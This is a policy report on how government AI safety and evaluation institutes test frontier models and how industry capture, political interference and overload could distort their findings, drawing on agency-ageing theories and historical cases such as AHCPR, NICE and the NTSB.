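# Capture, political pressure and overload in new AI safety and evaluation institutes

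## What are AI safety institutes, and what are capture, political interference and overload?

An AI safety institute is a state-backed body that tests advanced AI models, researches their risks and advises government, usually without any power to regulate. The British and American governments announced the first two in November 2023, around the time of an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England. The institutes concentrate on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They test whether these models could help someone mount a cyber-attack or make a chemical or biological weapon, whether the models can act on their own in ways people would struggle to control, and whether their safeguards hold.

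Oliver Ilott, who directed the British institute in 2024, described governments' core problem as "one of ignorance", according to dig.watch's *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?* The companies had the knowledge, and governments wanted some of their own. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes the British, American and Japanese institutes as small technical bodies inside government that focus on evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how well its safeguards work. Private evaluators, which are companies or non-profits outside government, run similar tests.

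An AI safety institute gets nearly everything it needs from companies and politicians with an interest in its results. Companies own the models it tests, and ministers control its budget and senior appointments. This leaves a young institute open to capture by the companies and interference by the politicians. It may also be overloaded, with more work than it can do. These problems can look much alike from outside.

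### Names, founding and powers

The UK AI Safety Institute became the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) on 14 February 2025. The US AI Safety Institute, part of the US Department of Commerce's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 (NIST, 2025). The centre changed its name again in autumn 2026. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out its current duties, though most of the record concerns it as CAISI.

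| | CAISI | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | November 2023 | November 2023 | January 2024 |
| Parent body | NIST, in the US Department of Commerce | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | European Commission |
| Legal basis | Executive decision: a presidential order at first, then a reform by the commerce secretary in 2025 | Decision of ministers | Decision of the Commission; powers from the EU's AI Act |
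| Powers | Makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations | Tests models by agreement with companies; is not a regulator | Evaluates models, investigates breaches of the AI Act, asks companies for corrective action |

Of the institutes that dig.watch surveyed, only the EU AI Office had regulatory authority. CAISI and UK AISI depend on voluntary access, which means that a company lets an evaluator test its models and can withdraw that permission. Japan, Singapore, Canada, South Korea and several other countries also have institutes. Their shared forum is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to the AI Security Institute.

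### One evaluation, from request to report

The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, describes in detail how UK AISI tests a model. For example, suppose a company plans to release a new model in four weeks.

The institute first has to select the model. The AI Safety Institute (2024) wrote in its early months that it did not have the capacity to test every released model, so it chose by estimated risk, using signs such as how much computing power went into training and how accessible the model would be. A model that isn't selected gets no test, so a staff shortage can decide the outcome at this stage, as can a minister who wants a foreign rival's model tested first.

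Testers do much of their preparation before anyone at the institute has used the model. They write down the risk they are testing for, the tasks, the scoring rules and the baselines, which are the scores of people or earlier models on the same tasks. They also draft the report, including the kind of headline claim they expect to make, and research directors and outside advisers review it. UK AISI calls this preregistration and does it to maintain quality under a deadline. It also leaves a record of what the testers meant to measure, which is useful to anyone worried about capture.

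Then the institute asks for access, and under a voluntary arrangement it can only ask. A good test, on the AI Security Institute's account, needs:

- a "helpful only" version of the model, without the training that makes the public version refuse harmful requests
- the ability to switch other safeguards on and off
- the ability to fine-tune the model, that is, to train it further on chosen examples
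- regular talks with the company's engineers, and the company's own test results

A company can withhold or limit any of these. If it provides only the version meant for the public, the testers may measure how often the model refuses and learn little about what a determined attacker could get out of it. UK AISI also wants assurances that the company will not log the tests. A company that kept the questions could train its next model to pass them.

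Araujo and colleagues think government status has probably helped institutes negotiate access, since a company that refuses risks stricter enforcement later.

UK AISI tests models in tiers, an approach it described in 2024 as a pilot and a work in progress. In the light tier, which is automated, the model answers questions that a second language model grades using experts' marking guides, and it attempts practical tasks such as finding a hidden "flag" in a target computer system. This takes a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting, and the institute has low confidence that it captures the most a model can do. If the results are worrying, the standard tier adds another one to two weeks, in which specialists tune prompts by hand and devise new attacks on the safeguards. A large jump in ability leads to the elevated tier, which can take several weeks. It includes full red-teaming,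 where experts try to draw harmful help out of the model, and sometimes a human uplift study, which compares people who have the model with people who have only existing tools such as internet search.

If testers have four weeks and spend one on the light tier and two on the standard tier, they have one week left for reporting and for work that may need several weeks. A company can therefore prevent a test without refusing it, just by setting the release date. UK AISI has considered doing most of the work earlier, on a "proxy" model similar to the final one, but in 2024 it had no precise definition of "similar".

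A shortage of testers can make an institute's results misleading in a way that is hard to detect. A model seldom shows everything it can do at the first attempt, so testers try to draw out more with better prompts, further training and added software tools, a process called elicitation. The AI Security Institute admitted that it had a long way to go before it could claim to get as much out of a model as a motivated attacker would. Less time spent on elicitation tends to produce lower scores, and readers can't tell from a low score alone whether the model is weak or the testers were rushed. An understaffed institute is therefore most likely to err by making a model seem safer than it is, which also suits the company that developed it.

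Finally, the draft report, now with real numbers, goes through checks, and the company receives the results, before release if time allows. UK AISI does not declare any system "safe", and has said it is not responsible for what companies then decide. The UK government says the findings are also shared with others, including national security partners and international counterparts. Only a selection is made public because the results often contain sensitive material, as UK AISI explained in November 2024.

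At this stage, the company can press for softer wording or claim that details are trade secrets. A minister can hold back publication. An overworked team may deliver its findings after the launch, when the company has least reason to act on them. UK AISI keeps its methods confidential, to stop companies or others from gaming the tests, and does not release its full results, so outsiders will have trouble telling any of this from an honest decision to withhold dangerous details.

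### Capture, interference and overload

Capture occurs when a public body's decisions steadily shift away from the public's interests and towards the interests of those it oversees. Imagine an institute with two hundred staff and a generous budget. One company complains that a biology test is unfair, and the institute drops it. Another dislikes the words "serious risk", and the institute leaves them out of its next two reports. Two years later, the institute no longer writes tests that a large developer might fail, although nobody has given an order or taken a bribe.

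Political interference is the use of appointments, budgets, reporting lines or publication orders to change what an institute finds or says. It differs from lawfully setting policy, which decides what the institute is for. For example, a minister might read a finished report on a favoured national company's AI model a week before a trade mission. It would be interference if he told the director to cut the chapter on cyber-attacks and replaced her when she refused.

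Overload is a lasting state in which a body has more duties than its staff, money and time can cover. For example, a new law might require a team of twelve testers to examine every frontier model before release. If twenty models arrive in one spring, the team might run the light tier of tests on all of them and the standard tier on three, and say so on the first page of every report.

More money would solve the twelve testers' problem, since they are honest but underfunded. It would not help the institute with two hundred staff, which has plenty of money already but is not honest. Political interference does not always favour industry. A government that has fallen out with a company could order a harsh report as easily as a mild one.

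Capture, political interference and overload also make each other worse. An institute with too few testers relies on the company's own results, which UK AISI requests anyway to calibrate its work. The less the institute can verify, the more its report repeats the company's account with the government's name on it. An institute that has completed little work also has little agency reputation, which is outsiders' belief that a body is competent, honest and useful. Politicians risk more when they override a body with a strong reputation. If few people rely on an institute's reports, a minister can suppress one with almost no political consequences. Interference can then drive out staff who have other job offers, leaving fewer people to do the work.

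Araujo and colleagues suggest that belonging to the state may lower an institute's risk of capture, because it ties the institute's agenda to the public interest more firmly than an industry-led arrangement would. That is plausible, but belonging to the state also exposes the institute to political interference.

### What would count as evidence

Overload is the easiest of these to demonstrate because much of it can be measured, including how many models fall under an institute's duties, how many it tested, how deep the tests went, and how many reports were late. The measurements need to cover about a year, since one bad quarter may only reflect an unusual number of releases. UK AISI's admission in 2024 that it could not test every model does not show overload, because it had no duty to test them all and choosing the riskiest is ordinary priority-setting. The institute would be overloaded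 if staff shortages, rather than companies refusing access, repeatedly kept it from testing models it had itself rated as high-risk.

A charge of capture should rest on a pattern of decisions, since any single decision may have a good technical reason. The best evidence would come from comparing preregistered plans with final reports across many evaluations. The charge would be hard to rebut if tests were repeatedly dropped and claims repeatedly weakened after companies commented, with no technical reason on file. The case would be stronger if a second tester with equal access repeatedly found dangers that the institute had missed, though overload could also explain that. Most of these documents are confidential, so outsiders can rarely make the comparison, and a lack of public proof is weak evidence either way.

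Friendly relations with industry do not by themselves prove capture. Testers need a company's engineers to explain the model, and UK AISI lists being a "constructive partner" to developers among the benefits of independent testing. Japan's institute is even closer to industry. According to dig.watch, some of its members, including leaders, work there part-time while keeping their company jobs. This arrangement creates an opportunity for capture, but only the institute's decisions could show whether capture has occurred. Araujo and colleagues describe critics who fear that closeness to industry will distort oversight, especially when oversight rests on voluntary commitments that began with the companies. The critics' argument is about incentives, and it can help an investigator decide where to look.

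Establishing political interference requires evidence of an act by somebody with authority, a finding that changed or never appeared, and a link between the two. Recent news about CAISI supplies some of this evidence. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) cites two unnamed former officials who say that the centre has been drawn closer to the White House and that its officials have been asked to report informally to an office there. It adds that the centre has stopped publishing its research. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing the news site The Information, gives poor coordination with the Commerce Department as the official reason for the change. Critics fear that the centre's findings could be altered or muted. Neither article establishes that anyone has altered a finding, or why the centre stopped publishing.

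A change of policy after an election is even weaker evidence of interference, because governments are elected partly to change what public bodies do. NIST's current list of duties for CAISI prioritises cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and the assessment of foreign systems, which is a choice of subjects. A minister can set policy by telling testers to spend the year on cyber-attacks, but telling them what to conclude about a particular model is interference. Interference is harder to rule out when a government drops a subject just as an unwelcome result on it is due. Judging that case requires knowing when the testers finished their draft, who had read it, and whether anyone had proposed the change of subject before then.

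## Are new agencies more exposed than old ones?

The British and American institutes turn three in November 2026, and scholars of public bodies disagree about whether agencies that young are more at risk than older ones. Some think agencies are boldest when young and are captured by industry later. Others think organisations are most likely to fail in their first years. These views are partly about different dangers, since an agency can be bold but incompetent, or competent but about to lose its funding.

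### Bold in youth, captured in old age

Marver Bernstein, an American political scientist, made the best-known case for the first view in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955). He studied regulatory commissions, which are boards with legal power over an industry. An early one was the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress set up in 1887 to control the railways. He thought commissions pass through four stages:

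1. Gestation. A grievance builds, sometimes over decades, until reformers push a law through. The law is a compromise, so the commission's aims are vague.
2. Youth. The commission starts with a crusading spirit and little experience. The industry is better organised and fights it in the courts, while the reformers assume they have won and turn to other causes.
3. Maturity. With its public support gone, the commission settles into precedent and procedure. Its staff deal with the industry every day and begin to worry about the industry's health.
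4. Old age. The commission protects established firms and resists change. Legislators see little reason to fund it well, and it drifts until a scandal starts the process again.

Bernstein's explanation depends on who stays interested in the agency. Weingast (1978), in *A Representative Legislature and Regulatory Agency Capture*, restates it in terms of political rewards. Once voters stop choosing candidates based on the issue, only the industry still rewards politicians for taking an interest in the agency, so politicians steer it in the industry's favor.

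Weingast also found a weakness in the usual evidence. Under a rival theory, "cartel-by-design", industries seek regulation to escape competition, so the agency serves them from its first day. To tell which theory explains a forty-year-old commission that protects railway companies, researchers need to know what it did when it was young. He also argued that a captured agency can revive if the public takes up its subject again. He tested this with budgets, reasoning that serving scattered consumers costs an agency more than serving an organised industry, so Congress's intentions should show in its appropriations. His version fitted four of the five areas he studied, including product safety and nuclear power, but failed for the Food and Drug Administration. He called the results preliminary.

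If he is right, age matters mainly because public attention tends to fade. An AI safety institute would be safest from capture in the year after a frightening incident and most exposed during a long period without one, whatever its age.

The early boldness Bernstein describes in regulatory commissions may not carry over to AI safety institutes. His commissions were bold because a long public campaign had created them and their first staff believed in it. The AI safety institutes were set up quickly, without a mass movement that had spent years demanding them. They also had to ask companies for access from the start, whereas a railway commission could issue orders. An institute could therefore start in something like Bernstein's third stage, with daily contact with the industry and almost none with the public.

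### The liability of newness

By contrast, the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe argued in a 1965 essay that new organisations fail more often than old ones, which he called the "liability of newness". Ruef (2002), in *Unpacking the Liability of Aging*, summarises the reasons. A new organisation's core technology may be unproven. Its staff have to learn roles that nobody held before them, work out standard procedures, and come to trust colleagues they have only just met. According to Nonprofit Quarterly, Stinchcombe also argued that a new organisation has yet to build stable relationships with outsiders.

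This describes a testing institute rather well. UK AISI was still piloting its methods in 2024. A tester who disagrees with a company's engineer has few precedents to cite. If the only person who knows how to run a biology test leaves, the institute may no longer be able to run it.

Researchers have since disputed how the risk of failure changes as an organization ages. Some found that failures are rare in the first months, then become more common, then decline. They called this pattern a "liability of adolescence" and attributed it to a honeymoon period, when the founders can rely on their starting money and their supporters' goodwill. For a public body, the equivalent would be its first budget and the support of the minister who wanted it.

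Yang and Aldrich (2017), in *"The liability of newness" revisited*, suspected that much of the earlier research had begun observing firms too late. Most studies drew their samples from registers of firms, which omit any firm that collapses before registering. Yang and Aldrich used a survey that screened 31,845 American adults to find people just starting to set up a business, with monthly information on what those people then did. The early risk of failure was much higher than previous research had found. Founders' actions after starting, such as raising more money and establishing routines, also mattered more than what they had at the outset.

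All this evidence comes from businesses, which fail differently from government offices. A firm that can't pay its staff closes, but an institute in the same position may keep its name and its place in the ministry while testing fewer models, less thoroughly. Stinchcombe's reasons therefore predict overload better than they predict abolition.

Stinchcombe also argued that organisations tend to keep the structures and strategies they started with, and these may suit the world less and less as the organisation ages. Ruef calls this danger a "liability of obsolescence". Stix (2021), in *Foundations for the Future*, similarly warns that new AI governance institutions are difficult to change once established and that early choices constrain later ones. An institute built around voluntary access in 2023 may find it hard to work any other way in 2028, even if companies become less willing to cooperate.

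### How often governments abolish agencies

Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, counted how often the US government closes its agencies, which neither Bernstein nor Stinchcombe had done. Of 426 federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997, 251 had ended by the close of 1997 (59 per cent, although the article prints 62). Lewis counted an agency as ended if the government eliminated it outright, or if it lost its name, location and functions together.

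Lewis measured the risk with a hazard rate, which is the probability that an agency ends in a given year if it has lasted until then. His main findings were:

- A president from a different party than the one in office at the agency's creation raised the hazard by about 67 per cent.
- The hazard was about twice as high when one party held both the presidency and Congress as when the parties shared power.
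- Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action.

He argues that a statute makes a difference because ending a statutory agency generally takes an act of the legislature, and because such an agency can more easily cultivate supporters on the committees that authorise and fund it.

CAISI scores badly on all of these. It began by executive decision under a Democratic president and a divided Congress, and since January 2025 it has worked under a Republican president and a Republican Congress. Multiplying Lewis's estimates for a change of president's party and for unified government gives a yearly risk of termination a little over three times the level when the centre was founded. This is only an illustration, because his sample left out research institutions, purely advisory bodies and offices too small for the government's own directory, and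 CAISI might have been excluded on any of those grounds. His measure is also limited because an agency can survive in his data while its work changes a great deal. He wouldn't have counted CAISI's renaming in 2025 as an ending.

In a later article, *Political Learning from Rare Events* (2004), Lewis and Daniel Carpenter, another political scientist, asked at what age an agency is most at risk of closure. They started from the observation that politicians seldom hear about an agency unless something has gone wrong. In their model, a politician creates an agency without knowing how often it will blunder or defy her, and each public failure makes her more pessimistic about it. She closes the agency when the losses she expects from keeping it exceed the losses from closing it by some margin. She requires this margin because closure is hard to reverse and waiting would tell her more.

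The hazard at age *t* is *h(t) = g(t) / (1 − G(t))*, where *G(t)* is the probability that the agency has ended by age *t* and *g(t)* is the rate at which that probability grows. In the model, *h(t)* starts at zero, when the politician has learnt nothing, and rises to a single peak as the failures of bad agencies come to light. It then falls because most of the remaining agencies have given little cause for complaint.

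Carpenter and Lewis tested this on 398 agencies from the same data, leaving out those meant to be temporary, and found that the risk of closure rose and then fell. In their least restrictive model, the odds of closure were roughly twice as high in the fifth year as in the first, but the difference was barely significant at the loosest conventional threshold. The timing of the peak is also uncertain. The second and fifth years were statistically indistinguishable, and other versions of the model put the peak between five and twelve years, with Carpenter and Lewis favoring twelve in their conclusion. A three-year-old agency is probably past its safest period and not yet through its riskiest, but the data don't support a much more precise conclusion.

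### Reputation as protection

In *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001), Carpenter studied how some American departments between the 1860s and the 1920s came to do things that politicians had not planned and would have had trouble stopping. The Post Office and the Department of Agriculture won new programmes because many separate groups, including farmers, reformers and professional associations, believed that these departments could do something no other body could. A politician who overruled either department would have offended all those groups at once. The Interior Department never built such a following and had much less freedom.

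Daniel Carpenter's book on the Food and Drug Administration, *Reputation and Power* (2010), divides an agency's reputation into several parts. Audiences may judge its results, its honesty and protection of people, its expertise, and the fairness of its procedures. An agency can be strong on one of these and weak on another. A testing institute might impress computer scientists with its expertise while the public has never heard of it.

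On this account, an institute can expect autonomy only if it has done useful work that several audiences know about; lasting three years is not enough. Confidentiality makes it difficult for the work to become known, since much of what the institutes find stays unpublished. A discovery that prevents a disaster will do little for the institute's reputation if only the company and a few officials hear of it.

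Among the UK's executive agencies between 1989 and 2012, ministers tended to close those that earlier ministers had created, and were more likely to do so when an agency got a lot of media attention. Agencies that met their performance targets were no safer than those that missed them. This doesn't refute Carpenter, because meeting a target isn't the same as having a reputation, but it suggests that good work and publicity are poor protection if no group outside government would miss the agency.

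### What the theories predict at three years

| Account | Main threat | Expected exposure of a three-year-old institute | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein | Capture, after public support fades | Low now, rising later | A public that stays interested |
| Stinchcombe | Failure from missing routines, roles and trust | High, then falling | Time, money and settled procedures |
| Carpenter on reputation | Politicians overriding its judgement | High, unless several audiences already value its work | Visible, distinctive competence |
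| Lewis | Abolition by political opponents | Depends more on who governs than on age | A statute; divided government |
| Carpenter and Lewis | Abolition after public failures | Rising or near its peak | Few visible failures; a high cost of closure |

Most of these theories can be true together because they predict different things. Bernstein predicts which way an agency's decisions will lean, Stinchcombe whether it can do its job, and Lewis whether it will continue to exist. They conflict in two places. Stinchcombe expects risk to be highest when an agency is created, while Carpenter and Lewis expect almost none then, and the evidence from American agencies favours Carpenter and Lewis. Bernstein also treats youth as a defence against industry, which is hard to reconcile with Stinchcombe if inexperienced officials depend on companies to explain the technology. Later models of capture through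 information and access develop this argument about dependence, which seems stronger than Bernstein's for a body without legal powers.

Three earlier bodies provide a rough test because, like the institutes, they produced evidence and advice more than binding rules, and each faced a powerful interest while it was new.

### A back-pain guideline and the agency that published it

Congress created the Agency for Health Care Policy and Research (AHCPR) in 1989 with little opposition, according to *AHCPR and the changing politics of health services research* (2003). Researchers had found that doctors in different parts of the country treated the same conditions very differently, which suggested that some treatment was unnecessary. The agency's job was to find out which treatments worked. It issued 19 clinical guidelines, each written by a separate panel of outside experts.

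Guideline No. 14, on acute low back problems in adults, appeared in December 1994. According to Washington Monthly, the panel found little evidence for surgery as a first treatment and advised trying other methods first. Richard Deyo, a doctor who worked on the guideline, said it concluded that spinal fusion, an operation that joins vertebrae, had little place in managing acute back pain. Government Executive's *Reinventing a Health Agency* (1997) cites a broader version from the Chicago Tribune, which reported that the guideline had called most spinal surgery for back pain unnecessary. An evaluator of AI models could face the same problem if the press reported a careful finding about one model and one kind of misuse as "government says model is dangerous".

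Surgeons objected, and some organised opposition. In Dynamic Chiropractic's *AHCPR Low Back Guideline Is Obsolete, Says Richard Deyo, MD*, Deyo blames groups such as the North American Spine Society for adding to the furor and describes a well-organised campaign of letters to Congress. Both Deyo and the magazine had a stake in the argument, but The New Republic's *The North American Spine Society Has A Track Record* quotes a scholarly history from *Health Affairs* that also says an association of back surgeons worked in 1995 to have the agency defunded.

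In 1995 the House of Representatives voted to end the agency's funding. The agency survived, but Congress cut its budget by roughly a fifth. In 1996 it ended its guideline programme and began paying outside centres to review the evidence, leaving others to turn the reviews into recommendations. In 1999 Congress reauthorised it by a large margin and renamed it the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, dropping the word "policy".

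The agency's head, John Eisenberg, presented the change as a reinvention that would give it a bigger voice in improving health care. Critics saw it as a retreat under pressure. Deyo thought the guidelines took too long to publish and had become obsolete within 18 months of release, which lends Eisenberg's account some support. An agency might reasonably drop a slow product, but the change came a year after the House vote, which makes it hard to believe that speed was the only consideration.

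It is also uncertain how much damage the surgeons did by themselves. Health Policy Exchange (2013) notes that people associated AHCPR with President Clinton's failed health reform, and that the agency had few defenders left in Congress after Republicans won the 1994 elections. The same Congress abolished the Bureau of Mines and the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science. AHCPR might well have lost funding even if surgeons had not opposed it. Their campaign probably mattered most because it let politicians who already disliked the agency cite surgeons' objections.

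AHCPR was protected partly because its opponents controlled only part of the government, as Lewis's figures on divided government would suggest. Its statute helped less, because Congress can use the annual budget to deprive a statutory body of money without repealing anything. The agency was in its sixth year when the attack came, near the start of the age range in which Carpenter and Lewis found the greatest danger. It then became safer by giving up the work that had made it enemies. UK AISI already avoids one kind of dispute by declining to call any system safe. AHCPR's experience suggests that an institute may come under pressure to drop more tasks until none of its remaining work offends anyone.

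### NICE and the flu drug

Britain's National Institute for Clinical Excellence (NICE) had less time to prepare. It opened in April 1999 to advise the National Health Service on which treatments were worth paying for. That October it advised against prescribing zanamivir, a new flu drug sold as Relenza, in the coming winter. Trials indicated that the drug shortened flu by about a day in otherwise healthy people, but they included too few elderly or chronically ill patients to show whether it helped those at most risk.

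Zanamivir's maker, Glaxo Wellcome, was one of Britain's largest companies. Its chairman, Sir Richard Sykes, protested to the government and warned that the company might take its business elsewhere. The health secretary, Frank Dobson, still accepted NICE's advice. In November 2000 NICE issued new guidance recommending the drug for adults at high risk, provided that flu was circulating and they started treatment soon after symptoms began. It still did not recommend the drug for healthy adults.

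Critics in the medical press thought NICE had given way. There is a case that it instead responded to new evidence. Its first advice covered a single winter and identified a specific gap in the evidence, and the company had since submitted more data on high-risk patients. The revised guidance also left out healthy adults, the larger market, whom NICE could have included if it had simply wanted to please Glaxo Wellcome. But the critics doubted that the extra data showed a reduction in serious complications, which mattered most. NICE also had good reason to avoid another fight with a company that had threatened to leave the country.

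The public facts fit both explanations, though the new evidence seems more likely to be the main cause. This would be easier to judge if NICE had written down in 1999 exactly what result would change its decision. UK AISI's preregistered plans would help in a similar dispute if outsiders could eventually see them.

In October 1999, NICE was six months old and had no established reputation to protect it. It also had no law of its own, because ministers had created it by order under existing health legislation. Its protection came from a minister willing to back it and a health service that saved money whenever it recommended against a treatment. But when an AI safety institute reports a dangerous capability, no part of government saves money, and the ministry that wants investment from AI companies may wish the institute had kept quiet.

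### Why crash investigators left the Department of Transportation

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends changes but can't order anyone to make them. It began work in 1967 inside the new Department of Transportation. The law required it to reach its conclusions independently of the secretary of transportation, but it relied on the department for money and administrative support. Many of its recommendations went to the Federal Aviation Administration, which was also part of the department.

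A dispute over the DC-10 airliner's cargo door shows why that arrangement was awkward. In 1972 the door blew off a DC-10 in flight over Ontario, but the crew managed to land. The board recommended changes to the door and the cabin floor, but the aviation regulator issued no binding order and relied on the manufacturer to fix the door voluntarily. In March 1974 another DC-10 lost its cargo door near Paris, and all 346 people aboard died.

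The Independent Safety Board Act of 1974 separated the National Transportation Safety Board from the Department of Transportation, effective in 1975. Congress explained in the Act that the board had to investigate accidents in industries that other agencies regulated, review those agencies' rules and practices, and publish conclusions that might embarrass them or their officials. It declared that no agency could do this properly unless it was "totally separate and independent" of every other agency.

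The danger Congress described was chiefly political and administrative. An investigator should not depend on funding from a department it might have to blame. CAISI is in a comparable position within the Department of Commerce, which also promotes American industry. However, CAISI does not currently investigate the department's failures.

The separate statute gave board members fixed terms and limited how many could come from one party. The board also has advantages that no reorganisation could supply. It has legal power to obtain wreckage and records, so it doesn't depend on an airline's goodwill. Each major crash renews public interest in its work, and Weingast thought such interest kept agencies from decaying. Airlines also benefit when passengers believe that someone competent is investigating. Even so, President Trump removed the board's vice-chairman, Alvin Brown, in May 2025, half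 a century after the board became independent.

The NTSB is also weak evidence about how new agencies fare, because in 1967 it took over accident investigators and procedures from the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had been doing the work for decades. AI safety institutes had to invent many of their methods, and no older agency could supply staff with the right training.

### Evidence bodies that did not survive

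All three organisations still exist, so they are a poor guide to how often such bodies survive. A historian who looked only at survivors would conclude that evidence bodies usually overcome their early troubles, and might attribute their survival to features that the defunct ones also had.

The obvious comparison is the Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress founded in 1972 to explain the effects of new technology. It had a statute and a long record of published work, and it was well past the age at which agencies in Carpenter and Lewis's data were most likely to be closed. It still closed after 23 years, within a year of its opponents winning control of Congress. Republican leaders said they were closing it to save money, but Carpenter and Lewis report that many Republicans also resented its expansion into subjects outside its original remit, such as health care.

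The Bureau of Agricultural Economics, founded in 1922, was older still. President Eisenhower's agriculture secretary, Ezra Taft Benson, dissolved it in 1953, and other agencies took over its functions. Lewis records that it had angered members of Congress with its forecasts of cotton prices, and Southern conservatives with a survey that touched on race in a Mississippi community. The conservative Farm Bureau Federation had consistently opposed it.

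These closures are evidence against any simple rule that agencies become safe as they age. They also don't fit Bernstein's pattern, in which an old agency has come to accommodate the powerful interests around it. Decades after their founding, both bodies were still producing findings that somebody powerful disliked.

Two closures and three survivals, all chosen because they are well documented, are not enough to estimate how much difference a statute or a separate budget makes. The cases also can't show how many findings officials softened in advance to avoid a fight, since those disputes never became public. A proper test would follow every evidence-producing body created over several decades, including small ones that closed unnoticed, and record who attacked each one, when, and what it stopped doing afterwards. Lewis's figures come closest to this for American agencies in general, but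 he left out most research and advisory bodies.

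## How can companies influence the institute that tests them?

CAISI and UK AISI need a company's permission to test any of its models before release. NICE did not need Glaxo Wellcome's permission to review its drug, although the company could complain to ministers. An AI company can also influence its testers through the information it gives them and the staff who move between the two, and it may get a say over what they test and publish. There is good evidence that the institutes are exposed to this kind of influence, but evidence that a company has changed an institute's findings is much harder to find.

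### Interviews from early 2024

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to study company influence on American AI policy systematically. The researchers held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics and people from think tanks and advocacy groups. Most interviewees were American, and a few were from Britain and the European Union. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI models. They showed each interviewee a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

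| Channel | Interviews that named it | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Persuading officials that certain risks or solutions are the important ones |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and briefings |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding researchers whose work reaches officials |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding facts, or releasing only the flattering ones |
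| Status | 7 | Benefiting from officials' deference to technical brilliance or fame |
| Media capture | 7 | Sponsored or friendly coverage |

Wei and colleagues count industry influence as capture only if it produces a policy that harms the public interest. Most interviewees didn't think American AI policy met that definition, though many worried about how much influence the companies had. They mainly feared that the companies would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using rules to hold back competitors, and one of those thought barriers to entry were irrelevant when a single training run costs a billion dollars.

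These interviews are now mostly of historical interest. They took place when the US institute was only about three months old, and the questions were about AI policy in general. The sample wasn't random, and how often interviewees mentioned a channel is weak evidence of how well it works. Some of the findings are also out of date. No interviewee thought that companies were trying to shape the structure of oversight, but by June 2026 OpenAI was lobbying Congress about how the government should test models.

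### Access that a company can withdraw

An institute that needs companies' permission to test their models will want to test the same few companies' models again next year. This can affect the institute's behaviour even if no company makes a threat, because the staff know they could lose access.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reviews research on outside evaluators and finds that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form. Researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), outside evaluators typically get limited access, little technical information and little time. Companies have some legitimate reasons for limiting access, since wider access takes up their engineers' time and could lead to leaks.

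This research covers outside evaluators in general. No company is publicly known to have ended a state institute's access because of an adverse report. Companies may value the relationship too much to end access, or the institutes may avoid writing reports that would provoke them to do so.

A simple calculation shows how the second explanation could work. It is this report's own illustration, and the numbers are invented. Suppose access to a company's models is worth *A* to an institute each year. The institute has a finding that would embarrass the company, and publishing it candidly brings a one-time benefit of *C*. If the institute publishes, the company ends access for good with probability *p*. The institute values a benefit next year at *d* times the same benefit this year, where *d*, the discount factor, is between 0 and 1.

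If access ends, the institute loses *dA* next year, *d²A* the year after, and so on, which adds up to *dA/(1 − d)*. It faces this loss with probability *p*, so it publishes only if

*C > p·d·A/(1 − d)*

With *A* set to 1, all values are measured in years of access. If *d* is 0.9, permanently losing access is a loss to the institute equivalent to nine years of access.

| Situation | *p* | *d* | The report must be worth more than |
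|---|---|---|---|
| The company may well end access | 0.3 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Ending access would embarrass the company | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| The company may well end access, but the institute expects to close soon | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| The institute has a legal right of access | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

In the first situation, the institute would withhold a report as valuable as two years of access. An official who sincerely wants to protect the public could withhold one report so that the institute can keep testing.

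In the third situation, an institute with a short future has less to lose by being candid, so it publishes more readily than a secure one facing the same company. A statute that protected an institute from abolition without giving it a right of access could therefore make it more cautious about offending companies. This effect may be small in practice, but it is a reason not to equate job security with independence.

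The calculation omits several things that would change the answer. It assumes that the company either ends access or does nothing. A company could instead provide the next model a week late, or without the "helpful only" version. If the company is twice as likely to do this as to end access, and the institute loses half the value of its access, the bar is still 2.7. The company could blame either on a busy release schedule, so the milder punishment is probably the more realistic danger.

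The probability *p* also depends on what the company would lose. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (2026), from the AI policy news site Transformer, reports that the US administration put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Companies that depend on such decisions have good reason to stay on friendly terms with Washington. But the article also describes CAISI as peripheral to both decisions, so a company might offend CAISI without offending the officials who make them.

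Other companies are also watching, and one candid report could make several of them more guarded. But access isn't worth much to an institute that never reports anything unwelcome, so *A* should fall if the institute keeps giving in. The institute can also warn ministers privately, which is less risky than publishing and achieves some of the same results.

The zero in the last row is too low. A company with a legal duty to provide access can still go to court or answer requests slowly, and the law would not stop a minister from punishing the institute for the same report.

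### Company data, tools and computing power

A company rarely gives outsiders a copy of its most advanced model. Testers usually reach it through the company's own systems, so the company controls which version they see, how many questions they can ask it and how much they learn about its training. In 2023, the UK government promised its institute priority access to public supercomputers. That helps with the institute's own research and with models that anyone can download, but it doesn't let the institute run a closed model without the developer's cooperation.

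*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes how Meta submitted a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model optimised for conversational style to LM Arena, a public leaderboard. This version differed substantially from the model the public received. A state institute could face the same problem if it could not check that the model it tested was the one the company released.

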